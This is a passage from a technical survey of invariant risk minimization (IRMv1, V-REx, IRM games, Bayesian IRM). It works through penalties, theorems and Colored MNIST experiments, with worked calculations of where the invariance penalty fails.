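If g_e is positive, the model is overconfident in that environment, and multiplying every logit by a number slightly below 1 would lower the loss. If g_e is negative, the model is underconfident there. When colour is more reliable in one environment than in the other, a predictor that relies on colour cannot have the right level of confidence in both, and IRMv1 penalizes this mismatch.

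The original constraint compares w with every possible classifier, while IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the network's output would lower the loss. A network that outputs zero for every input passes this check even when another constant would predict better. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the ordinary loss to rule out that predictor. They leave open whether there are non-invariant predictors that neither term rules out, and later work found that there are.

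### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

Neural networks usually train on small random batches, and squaring a batch's gradient overestimates the penalty on average. The average gradient over b examples is the true gradient plus random noise, so its expected square is the true gradient squared plus 1/b times the variance of a single example's gradient. This extra term is positive even for a perfectly invariant predictor, and it does not depend on differences between environments.

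Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by drawing two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying their gradients. Because the noise in the two batches is independent, it averages out of the product. Marr Lab's *Trainer IRM*, the documentation of a software implementation, describes the usual shortcut of splitting one batch into two halves. A training step then looks like this:

```
loss_total = 0
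penalty_total = 0
w = 1.0                        # never updated

for each training environment e:
    draw a batch from e and split it into halves A and B
    loss_A = average loss of w * Phi(x) on A
    loss_B = average loss of w * Phi(x) on B
    g_A = derivative of loss_A with respect to w
    g_B = derivative of loss_B with respect to w
    loss_total    += (loss_A + loss_B) / 2
    penalty_total += g_A * g_B

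take a gradient step on Phi for: loss_total + lambda * penalty_total
```

The product can be negative in a given step, although its average cannot. The final line differentiates g_A and g_B, which are already derivatives, so the software must record how it computed them.

Arjovsky and colleagues include a short program of this kind for a version of the chain with two causes and two effects. It multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000. All four coefficients start at 1, well away from the zero predictor. The causal solution has a coefficient of 1 for each cause and 0 for each effect.

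### The theorem for linear models

Two environments were enough in the chain because it has only two features. For more features, Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general result, which assumes that

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε and X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

Z₁ stands for hidden variables with a stable linear effect γ on the label, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ stands for everything else, and may be related to Z₁ and the noise in any way, differently in each environment. The model receives only X, a fixed linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ from which Z₁ can be recovered linearly. In the simplest case, Z₁ contains the causes of the label and Z₂ its effects, but the setup does not require a causal graph, normally distributed data, or environments that come from particular kinds of intervention.

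The theorem concerns a linear representation Φ of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the d inputs. It requires more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and these must be sufficiently diverse. Formally, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε]

computed in each environment, must together span more than d − r dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues call this condition linear general position. Under it, a classifier that is optimal on top of Φ in all the training environments is optimal in all possible environments.

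The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor differs from the stable one by a nonzero vector x. The normal equations then require Φ to map the vector E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε] to zero in every training environment. A representation of rank r can map only d − r dimensions to zero, but diverse environments produce vectors that span more than d − r dimensions. So the predictor must be the stable one.

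If the links between the inputs and the noise are held fixed, the diversity requirement holds for all choices of input covariances E[XXᵀ] except a set of measure zero. Random subsets of one dataset are an exception because they all follow the same distribution, so each additional subset repeats the condition that the first one imposed. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn against splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable, since this may create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relationship.

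The requirement on the number of environments is harder to meet. With 100 inputs, the formula requires 53 environments for a representation of rank 50, 101 for rank 10, and 200 for rank 1, so a representation that keeps more information requires fewer. Meeting the formula is sufficient but not always necessary. It gives four environments for the chain, where two were enough.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the theorem applies when both Φ and w are linear, so it does not cover neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the argument by supposing that each environment's penalty removes one degree of freedom from the possible representations, but they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it usually holds. If the same counting applied, the number of environments would have to grow with the number of parameters in the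 representation, which can be in the millions. They still expected two environments to be enough in many practical problems, and supported this with experiments.

### Simulated regression tests

The first experiment extends the chain to ten causes and ten effects and uses three environments, in which the standard deviation of certain noise terms is 0.2, 2 and 5, respectively. Arjovsky and colleagues ran eight variants, which combined three choices: whether a hidden variable influenced the causes, label and effects together, whether the environments changed the noise in the label or in its effects, and whether the model received the original variables or a scrambled mixture of them. They used the third environment to choose λ.

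IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight variants, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP was as conservative as expected. It excluded the effects from the model but missed many of the causes.

These results depend on the scale of the true weights. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021) repeated linear tests of this kind with different true weights. With weights drawn from a normal distribution with a spread of 0.35, IRM beat ERM in every setting. Reducing the spread to 0.1 moved the size of the best weights further from 1, and ERM then beat IRM in every setting. Changing the size of the weights does not make the spurious features more or less spurious, so the ranking of a method that depended only on invariance should not reverse.

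### Colored MNIST

The second experiment, Colored MNIST, became the standard test for IRM. It starts from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and builds each example in four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25%. The result is the label that the model has to predict.
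3. Choose a colour code equal to the final label, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment, while shape agrees 75% of the time in all three. Since colour depends on the label after the random flips, it is an effect of the label, like X₂ in the chain.

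The design depends on the noisy labels. With clean labels, a network that recognized the digits perfectly would make no errors in any environment, so ERM would favour shape. With 25% noise, colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in both training environments, so even the best possible combination of the two features follows colour whenever they disagree.

Each training environment has 25,000 images. The models were small fully connected networks. The second version of the paper reports the following accuracies, in percent:

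| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

IRM raised test accuracy by almost 50 percentage points without any information identifying colour as the problem. The first version of the paper reported a similar test accuracy of 66.1%.

IRM was less accurate than the colourless model, by 6.1 points in testing and 2.7 points in training, so giving up colour does not explain all of its lost accuracy. Its accuracy also fell by 3.9 points between training and testing, compared with 0.5 points for the colourless model, which suggests that it still used colour to some extent.

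Arjovsky and colleagues checked invariance directly by plotting, for each environment, how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. The curves were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs. The researchers attributed this separation to the small number of examples there. Some curves also rose and then fell. Rescaling the output cannot reproduce that shape, so a test based on a linear classifier cannot describe the best classifier for these outputs.

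### The penalty worked by hand

A predictor with only one feature is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose it outputs the logit +h when the feature points to label 1 and −h when it points to label 0, and that the feature agrees with the label at rate p. Its expected cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + eʰ) − ph

and the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is

g = h(σ(h) − p)

The derivative is zero when σ(h) = p, in other words when the model's confidence equals the feature's actual reliability.

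For colour, p is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. ERM on the pooled data matches the average, 0.85, which gives h = log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.735. The model is then overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second:

g₁ = 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.8) ≈ 0.087

g₂ = 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.9) ≈ −0.087

The squares add up to a penalty of about 0.015, and the summed loss is 0.845.

For the digit's shape, p is 0.75 in both environments. The best logit is log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.099, both derivatives are zero, and the summed loss is 1.125.

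Using colour gives a loss about 0.28 lower than using shape, but a penalty about 0.015 higher. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for shape only when λ is greater than 0.28/0.015, or about 19. With λ at 1, it is much lower for colour.

This comparison keeps h fixed, but training can also change h. The next table shows what happens to the colour predictor as its logit shrinks.

| h | Summed loss | Penalty |
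|---|---|---|
| 1.735 | 0.845 | 0.0150 |
| 1.65 | 0.846 | 0.0143 |
| 0.8 | 0.982 | 0.0360 |
| 0.3 | 1.199 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1 | 1.319 | 0.0022 |
| 0 | 1.386 | 0 |

A small reduction in h lowers the penalty slightly. Reducing h further raises the penalty at first, because the model becomes underconfident in both environments, but once h is below about 0.3 the penalty falls towards zero. The model can therefore avoid the penalty either by switching to a stable feature or by keeping the spurious one and making every prediction close to 50%. If the model could use only colour, the second option would give the lowest objective value once λ exceeded about 37.

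The second way does not affect accuracy, which depends only on the logit's sign. A colour predictor with h = 0.01 still scores 85% in training and 10% in the test. In principle the ordinary loss favours shape, since 1.125 is less than 1.386, but the 0.26 difference is fixed, while the penalty grows in proportion to λ.

### Why the penalty weight starts low

The penalty weights used in practice are far above 19. For IRM on Colored MNIST, *DivIL* (2025) lists a λ of about 91,257, chosen by a random search over 50 trials and applied only after 190 of 501 training steps. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) uses a weight of one million, also after 190 rounds of training.

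At λ = 91,257, a penalty of just 0.000003 cancels the shape predictor's entire advantage in loss over the zero predictor, and chance alone produces a larger penalty. Between two sets of 25,000 images, the rate at which shape agrees with the label will typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points. Even with the best choice of h, this difference leaves an average penalty of about 0.000009, or 0.8 after multiplying by λ. The shape predictor's total is then about 1.9, compared with 1.386 for the zero predictor, so at this weight, shrinking the logits of a good predictor lowers the objective. This calculation is only a rough guide to real training runs, because a larger network has more ways to even out the two environments.

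Noise in small batches would make the problem much worse. With batches of 128 images, squaring the gradient directly would add about 0.0035 to the shape predictor's penalty, or more than 300 after weighting. Multiplying the gradients from two half-batches instead removes this error on average, though individual steps remain very noisy. *DivIL* avoids most of the noise by using batches of 25,000 images, the size of a whole training environment.

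A low λ at the beginning lets the network learn useful features before the penalty dominates training. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) varied the step at which λ jumps and found that the original program worked only when the jump came between roughly 200 and 300 steps. On an extended version of the dataset, no timing worked very well. On the original dataset, adding batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, made IRM work consistently, even without the jump. This fits the calculation above, because batch normalization makes it harder for the network to shrink its outputs, but the experiment did not test that explanation. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* found that shortening the initial phase to 50 of 200 rounds did not reduce accuracy in small-batch training.

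The initial phase must also end before the network memorizes its training data. If the network fits every example with near-zero loss, g_e is close to zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) shows that IRM then reduces to ERM.

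## Where the invariance penalty fails, and the proposed repairs

IRMv1 penalizes a derivative that can be zero even when the predictor is not invariant, for example when there are too few training environments or when the network fits every training example. Most proposed repairs address only one of these failures.

### Errors in confidence that cancel out

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) presents a case in which the derivative is zero for the wrong predictor. It reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁, which stands for the digit's shape, differs from Y with probability α, and X₂, which stands for its colour, differs from Y with probability β. Only β changes between environments. The loss is half the squared error, so the best output for an input is the average label given that input.

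With α at 0.25, as in the original dataset, IRMv1's condition leads to the right predictor, which outputs 0.5 or −0.5 depending only on shape. Kamath and colleagues lowered α to 0.1 and set β to 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments. This should make the task easier, because shape is more reliable than colour in both environments.

By symmetry, we can describe a predictor by two numbers: its output a when both bits are +1, and its output b when shape is +1 and colour is −1. For the opposite inputs it outputs −a and −b. The condition that no rescaling of the output lowers the loss is then

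(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b

Both sides are linear in β, so an equation that holds for two values of β holds for all of them, and more environments of this kind do not narrow the set of solutions. Collecting the terms that contain β gives

(b − a)(0.8(a + b) − 1) = 0

Either a = b, in which case the predictor ignores colour, or a + b = 1.25. The remaining terms leave four solutions: (0, 0), (0.8, 0.8), (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956). Only (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.8) satisfy the full IRM constraint. All four satisfy the constraint of scalar IRM, which considers only rescaling and which IRMv1 approximates, so scalar IRM selects the one with the lowest training loss.

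| Predictor | a | b | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column shows results for a test environment in which the colour correlation is reversed. (Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM there, but their values of a and b give 0.30, which doesn't change the ranking.) Scalar IRM does worse than ERM because it relies more on colour. As λ increases from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the scalar IRM predictor.

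The predictor passes because its two errors cancel. When shape and colour are both +1, the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other, so the predictor's output of 0.956 is too high in both. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5, so its output of 0.294 is too low in both. IRMv1 uses the sum of these errors weighted by the output, which is zero.

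Repeating the calculation for other values of α shows that the two extra solutions exist only if α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The 25% label noise in Colored MNIST happens to rule them out, so success on that dataset is weaker evidence for IRMv1 than it seems.

The failure in this example affects only the loss, not the accuracy. All three non-zero predictors in the table follow shape when shape and colour disagree, so each is 90% accurate in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on an image version of the problem, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, whereas IRMv1 had clearly done better on the original dataset. IRMv1's disadvantage was more visible with a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

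Full IRM can also select a predictor that does worse outside the training environments. Kamath and colleagues constructed a family of environments with exactly two useful invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ differs by environment and ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, although its loss can rise to almost 0.5 elsewhere. The loss can vary because invariance fixes the average label for each feature value, but not the proportion of inputs that are hard to predict.

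### Calibration and games

One repair is to examine every level of confidence separately. A classifier is calibrated across environments if, for every environment e and every probability p,

P_e(Y = 1 | predicted probability = p) = p

For example, among the images to which the model assigns a 70% chance of label 1, 70% must have label 1 in each environment. A penalty can sum the squared gaps between predicted and actual frequencies. This rules out the scalar solution above, because its errors at each output have the same sign in both environments and cancel only when summed across outputs.

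Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, show how calibration removes a spurious feature in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input x follows a normal distribution with variance σ² in each direction and mean

y(μ_c + θ_e μ_s)

Here μ_c is the direction of the stable signal, μ_s is the direction of the spurious one, and θ_e is the strength of the spurious correlation in environment e. The two directions are perpendicular. For a linear classifier with weights w and score s = w·x, the log-odds of the label being +1 are

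2s · w·(μ_c + θ_e μ_s) / (σ²‖w‖²)

A classifier that is calibrated in two environments must have the same log-odds in both for each score. If θ differs between them, this requires w·μ_s = 0, so the classifier cannot use the spurious direction.

This argument is about calibration on the underlying distributions. But a network that fits every training example with near certainty is almost perfectly calibrated on that data in every environment, whatever features it uses, so the penalty has to be computed on data the network has not already fitted.

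Another way to go beyond rescaling is to train a separate classifier for each environment. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, average these classifiers to make predictions:

w_av = (w₁ + … + w_m)/m

Training adjusts each w_e to reduce the risk R_e(w_av∘Φ) in its own environment while the other classifiers stay fixed. This is a game with the environments as players. At a Nash equilibrium, changing any one environment's classifier alone cannot lower that environment's risk.

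Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria give exactly the invariant predictors, provided the set of permitted classifiers is closed under addition and scalar multiplication. If some classifier w′ had a lower risk than w_av in environment e, changing w_e to m·w′ minus the sum of the other classifiers would make the average equal to w′. This would lower the risk in e, so w_av could not have been an equilibrium. The proof covers nonlinear classifiers, so the game's equilibria satisfy the full IRM constraint and not just the scalar one.

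Finding an equilibrium is harder, because the training procedure updates the classifiers in turn and nothing guarantees that it converges. On a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing, training accuracy began to swing between about 88%, when the average classifier relied heavily on colour, and 75%, when it hardly used colour. This happened because the classifier from one environment kept adding weight to colour while the other kept removing it. If the representation is the raw image and the classifiers are unrestricted, no equilibrium exists, because the best use of colour differs between the two environments.

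Ahuja and colleagues stop training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold they set after looking at the accuracy curve. Their results were about as good as IRM's on average and varied less between runs. But the stopping rule selects for lower training accuracy, so part of the gain may come from when they stop training rather than from the game itself.

### Penalizing differences in risk

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) drops the comparison of classifiers altogether. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes to minimize

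Σ_e R_e(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f))

where β is now the penalty weight. If a feature predicts the label better in one environment than in another, a model that relies on it will usually have different risks in the two, and the variance term penalizes the difference.

The method grew out of a worst-case objective. Group DRO protects against every mixture of the training environments. The minimax version of REx allows the mixture weights, which still add up to one, to fall to some negative value λ_min. Its objective is

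(1 − mλ_min) · max_e R_e + λ_min · Σ_e R_e

A negative weight extends the differences between the training environments beyond the range seen in training. If the colour correlation is 80% in one environment and 90% in another, extrapolation also covers 70%. As λ_min becomes more negative, the objective forces the risks to be equal. The variance version was simpler and more stable in experiments.

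In the two-bit example, a large weight β on the variance penalty gives the right answer. The scalar IRM predictor has losses of 0.15 and 0.17, so the variance of its losses is positive. Among symmetric predictors with equal risks, (0.8, 0.8) has the lowest loss, and full IRM selects the same predictor. The variance penalty would also penalize the invariant predictor whose loss depends on θ, but not the one with a constant loss.

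V-REx also addresses covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and label does not. The full set of features is then already invariant, so the IRM penalty does not favor any other predictor over the ERM solution, whereas V-REx puts more weight on the environment with the higher risk. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tests versions of Colored MNIST in which the environments also differ in how often certain digits or shades appear. With severe imbalance, IRM did not beat chance in any of 340 random hyperparameter settings. V-REx beat chance in 2% to 24% of settings, depending on the version, so it was also difficult to tune.

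Equal risks are a reasonable goal only if the environments are equally hard, and the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ shows what happens otherwise. If the variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is v, a predictor with weights b₁ and b₂ has the risk

v[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + (1 − b₂)²] + b₂²

With v at 10 and 20, the two risks are equal only if both squares are zero, which requires b₂ = 1 and b₁ = 0. A very large β therefore leads to the rule "predict Y = X₂", which relies entirely on the spurious feature. The causal rule has risks of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalizes it heavily. If the environments instead changed the noise in X₂, equal risks would require b₂ = 0, and V-REx would find the causal rule.

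The theory behind V-REx excludes the first case by assuming that Y is equally predictable for all inputs. Under this assumption, a linear model with equal risks recovers the causal coefficients if the environments set each input variable to three different values. With wrong coefficients, equal risks would require all three values to solve the same quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. Consistent with the calculation, V-REx did poorly on the simulated regression tasks from the IRM paper in which the amount of noise in Y varied by environment.

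V-REx can also reduce the variance of the risks by worsening performance in the best environment. With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the risks. Differentiating the objective shows that raising the lower risk improves the objective once the gap exceeds 2/β, which is 0.02 at β = 100.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) analyses this problem when one context has reliable supervision and the other has noisy supervision. Its remedy is to treat the risk in the reliable context as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient, so that the penalty can only change the risk in the noisy context. But sometimes the method needs to raise the lower risk. In Colored MNIST, the risk is lowest where colour best predicts the label, and a model that stops using colour must do worse there. The remedy is suitable when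 we know the lower risk comes from better supervision, not from a stronger spurious correlation.

In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) make a smaller change, replacing the variance with its square root. The slope of the variance shrinks to zero as the risks approach each other, so a finite β usually leaves some difference between them. The square root keeps a constant slope, so a large enough β can make the risks exactly equal. Xie and colleagues also derive a scheme for choosing β. The change does not help if the causal predictor itself has unequal risks.

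Penalties of this kind can remove useful features as well as spurious ones. *DivIL* calls this over-invariance and notes that, when the training environments are limited, IRMv1 and V-REx may keep only the part of the invariant features that behaves most uniformly across them.

### Too few environments

Suppose there are two training environments and two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1. In one environment, the first spurious feature has mean 2y and the second has mean 0. In the other environment, the means are swapped. Each feature is unstable, but their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments, so a predictor that uses the sum looks invariant.

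The example can be extended with a stable feature that has mean y and variance 1. This feature is 84% accurate by itself, while the sum of the spurious features is 92% accurate and all the features together are 96% accurate. Linear ERM gives the sum and the stable feature the same weight. This predictor has the lowest loss of any linear model and a penalty of zero, so IRMv1 yields the same predictor for every value of λ. In a new environment where the first spurious feature has mean −2y and the second has mean 0, the predictor's accuracy drops to 28%.

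None of the repairs described so far would help. The sum has the same relationship to the label in both training environments, so the predictor is calibrated and has equal risk in both, and it is an equilibrium of the game.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this result. They draw a label y of +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities, and then two sets of hidden features:

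z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I)

The parameters of the invariant features z_c are the same in every environment, while the mean and variance of the spurious features z_e depend on the environment. The model receives x = f(z_c, z_e), where f is a fixed function that loses no information. Let d_e be the number of spurious dimensions and E the number of training environments, and assume unlimited data from each environment.

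If f and the representation are linear, the result has a sharp threshold:

- If E > d_e, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only invariant features, except for coincidences in how the environments line up.
- If E ≤ d_e and the environments' means are linearly independent, there is a solution that uses spurious features, satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

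To prove the second part, Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a direction p in the space of spurious features such that

p·μ_e / σ_e² is the same in every training environment

The best weight for the combined feature p·z_e is proportional to this ratio, so one classifier is then optimal in every environment. The requirement gives E − 1 equations in d_e unknowns, which have a non-zero solution if E is no larger than d_e. In the example above, p gives equal weight to the two features. The extra feature carries information about the label, so using it lowers the training risk.

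When E exceeds d_e, at least one environment's mean is a combination of the others. Substituting that combination into the optimality conditions shows that they conflict unless the weights on the spurious features are zero. But the environments must also differ in the right way. In the example, adding a third environment where both spurious features have mean y would not help, because their sum would still have mean 2y.

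Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using no invariant features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant predictor in training. This tends to happen when there are far fewer environments than spurious dimensions.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on the number of environments with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features and almost 100% using the spurious ones. With up to six environments, IRM usually matched ERM and failed when the correlations reversed. With more than six, its accuracy was close to that of the best invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues' sufficient condition would have required more than nine. Even above the threshold, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were chosen carefully.

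Under the theorem, two environments are enough for Colored MNIST because colour is a single spurious dimension. Photographs from different hospitals may differ in dozens of ways, but few datasets have dozens of well-separated environments.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 does not reliably reach invariance and overfits when environments are limited. Its method extrapolates the IRMv1 penalty beyond the training distributions to imitate a more diverse set of environments, and it reports improvements in small simulations and with large networks. Extrapolation may make better use of small differences between environments. But if the IRMv1 penalty is zero in every training environment, any weighted combination of those penalties is also zero, so extrapolation of that form could not detect the sum feature in the example.

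### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear models, collecting more than d_e environments is not enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores spurious features on almost all the training data and uses them almost everywhere else.

The construction depends on the geometry of high-dimensional normal distributions. If the noise has variance 1 in each of d_e dimensions, nearly every example lies at a distance of about √d_e from its mean. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball of radius √(ε·d_e), with ε slightly above 1, around each environment's mean for each label. The representation then works as follows:

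- If z_e falls inside any of the balls, output only the invariant features.
- If z_e falls outside all of them, output the invariant and the spurious features, and use the ERM classifier.

The fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

With 1,000 spurious dimensions and ε = 1.5, the fraction p of examples that contribute to the IRM penalty is about 3 in 100 trillion. The penalty is roughly proportional to p², so no realistic dataset would reveal the problem. The predictor's ordinary loss is, if anything, slightly lower than the invariant predictor's.

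A new environment whose means are far enough from all the training means puts almost all its examples outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to ERM. If the distance is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e, the fraction that still falls inside is no more than

q = 2E · exp(−δ²)/(δ√π)

For ten training environments and δ = 3, q is less than 0.0005. If the ERM classifier worked reasonably well in each training environment and the spurious correlations then reverse strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds 0.975 − q. V-REx also fails on this construction, because if we measure risk by error rate, the risks differ by at most p and their variance is at most p²/4.

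Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can detect inputs from the training environments and treat them differently from other inputs. The theorem also proves only that such a predictor exists, and gradient descent may be unlikely to find anything like it. The theorem does show that the penalty doesn't constrain the predictor's behaviour on inputs unlike those seen in training. Good behaviour on those inputs has to come from the network's architecture, the training procedure or further assumptions about the data.

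Kamath and colleagues give one such assumption. Suppose a parameter such as β describes each environment, there are finitely many possible inputs, and the probability of every input and label is an analytic function of the parameter, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Almost any two environments then determine all the predictors that satisfy full IRM. An analytic function's values on a small interval determine it everywhere. If the probabilities are only continuous in the parameter, they can behave differently outside the training range, so even infinitely many training environments may be too few.

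This is consistent with the linear threshold. With finitely many inputs, there are essentially only finitely many representations to consider, and two randomly chosen environments will almost surely rule out each of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues allow a continuous range of combined features, so for any two given environments it is possible to find a combined feature that fits both. For scalar IRM, Kamath and colleagues could prove a similar guarantee only for a continuous range of training environments.

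### Why fitting every example disables the penalty

The IRMv1 penalty shrinks as a network fits its training examples more closely. Let m be an example's margin, the logit with its sign chosen so that positive means a correct prediction. The example contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ) to the derivative in the penalty. The table shows the result for a network that gives every example in an environment the same margin, using the λ of 91,257 from the Colored MNIST experiments.

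| Margin m | Ordinary loss | Size of the derivative | Penalty × λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 6,601 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 102 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 | 0.0000000002 |

Once the margins are large, the penalty does not distinguish a network that recognizes digits from one that uses colour and memorizes the exceptions, even when λ is very high.

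Wald and colleagues show that the penalty then pushes in the same direction as the ordinary loss. They add weight decay to IRMv1 for a linear model that can separate the training data. As the strength of the weight decay goes to zero, the solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. ERM with the same kind of loss also approaches this classifier.

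Their main theorem applies to any training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It uses the normal model with directions μ_c and μ_s from the discussion of calibration, two training environments, and more dimensions than examples. For suitable signal strengths, three statements hold with high probability:

- There is an algorithm that learns an accurate, nearly invariant classifier from the data.
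- It is possible to separate the training data with a positive margin.
- Any learned classifier that does separate the data with such a margin has an error of at least 50% in some environment with θ between −1 and 1.

In very high dimensions, only the part of a classifier w built from the training examples matters, because the true directions are random and any other part of w is almost perpendicular to them. We can therefore write w as a sum of c_i·y_i·x_i over the examples. The noise vectors of different examples are also almost perpendicular to each other, so the score of example i depends mostly on its own weight c_i. To classify every example correctly with a margin, the weights generally have to be positive.

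Invariance requires the spurious part of w to cancel. Suppose θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The spurious part is then proportional to the total weight of the first environment's examples plus half the total weight of the second's. It cancels only if one of these totals is negative, but then the classifier can't fit both environments. An interpolating classifier therefore keeps a spurious component. If this component is at least as large as the stable one, reversing the correlation lowers accuracy to 50% or less.

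The invariant classifier μ_c separates the training data, but many other classifiers separate it just as well, and no algorithm can reliably identify μ_c among them.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and it does not apply if θ is sufficiently negative in one environment, because positive weights can then cancel. It also requires the spurious signal to be considerably stronger than the stable one if the two environments have similar amounts of data and the margin is small.

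In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1, V-REx, group DRO and two methods that match feature distributions were more robust than ERM in low dimensions. Above roughly 100 dimensions, they began to fit the training data perfectly and lost this advantage, and IRMv1 became almost indistinguishable from ERM.

### Repairs for models that interpolate

Wald and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the invariance condition to a much smaller model. They split the data from each environment in half. On one half they train a classifier for each environment, w₁ and w₂, and let both interpolate. On the other half they learn only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, to combine the classifiers as v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. The combination must give positive examples the same average score in both environments.

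If we ignore noise and set θ to 1 and 0.5, w₁ is μ_c + μ_s and w₂ is μ_c + ½μ_s. Then w₂ − ½w₁ equals ½μ_c, so the spurious part cancels. Two numbers cannot fit hundreds of examples, so the invariance condition is still informative at this stage.

Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds, penalizing the difference between backgrounds in how often the model missed a waterbird. When they added this penalty to an ordinary linear classifier, it narrowed the gap only until the model reached about 1,000 features and began to interpolate. In a version of the two-stage method that reused the training data in the second stage, the penalty reduced the gap by an average of 20% at every model size. They did not aim for the best accuracy.

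Another repair adds an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the representation keeps. In practice, the variance of the features can stand in for the amount of information:

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖²] + γ · Var(Φ(X))

The last term does not vanish when the network fits every example. If shape alone predicts the labels, colour is unnecessary information and the bottleneck favours dropping it. But if colour is the simpler feature and fits most labels, the same pressure can remove shape. The variance term does not use environment labels, so by itself it is a generic regularizer. Attributing any gain from the combined method to invariance therefore requires a placebo control.

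Bayesian IRM changes the penalty itself. It replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers that are plausible given the data. Let q be this distribution for the pooled data and q_e the one for environment e alone. In outline, the penalty is

Σ_e ( E_{w~q}[R_e(w∘Φ)] − E_{w~q_e}[R_e(w∘Φ)] )

The penalty measures how much the risk in an environment would fall if the classifier could adapt to that environment. Limited data leaves many classifiers plausible, so the distributions q and q_e can differ even when one classifier fits every example and has zero gradient. The method depends on an approximation to these distributions and on a prior over classifiers. The prior also limits how closely the classifier can fit the data, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of the environments from that of regularization. The penalty still compares only the training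 environments, so it would accept the sum of the two spurious features in the earlier example.

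## Adversarial regularization

IRM and its repairs are based on how the features relate to the label in each environment. Adversarial regularization instead uses a second network, the adversary, to remove unwanted information from the features.

### Domain-adversarial training

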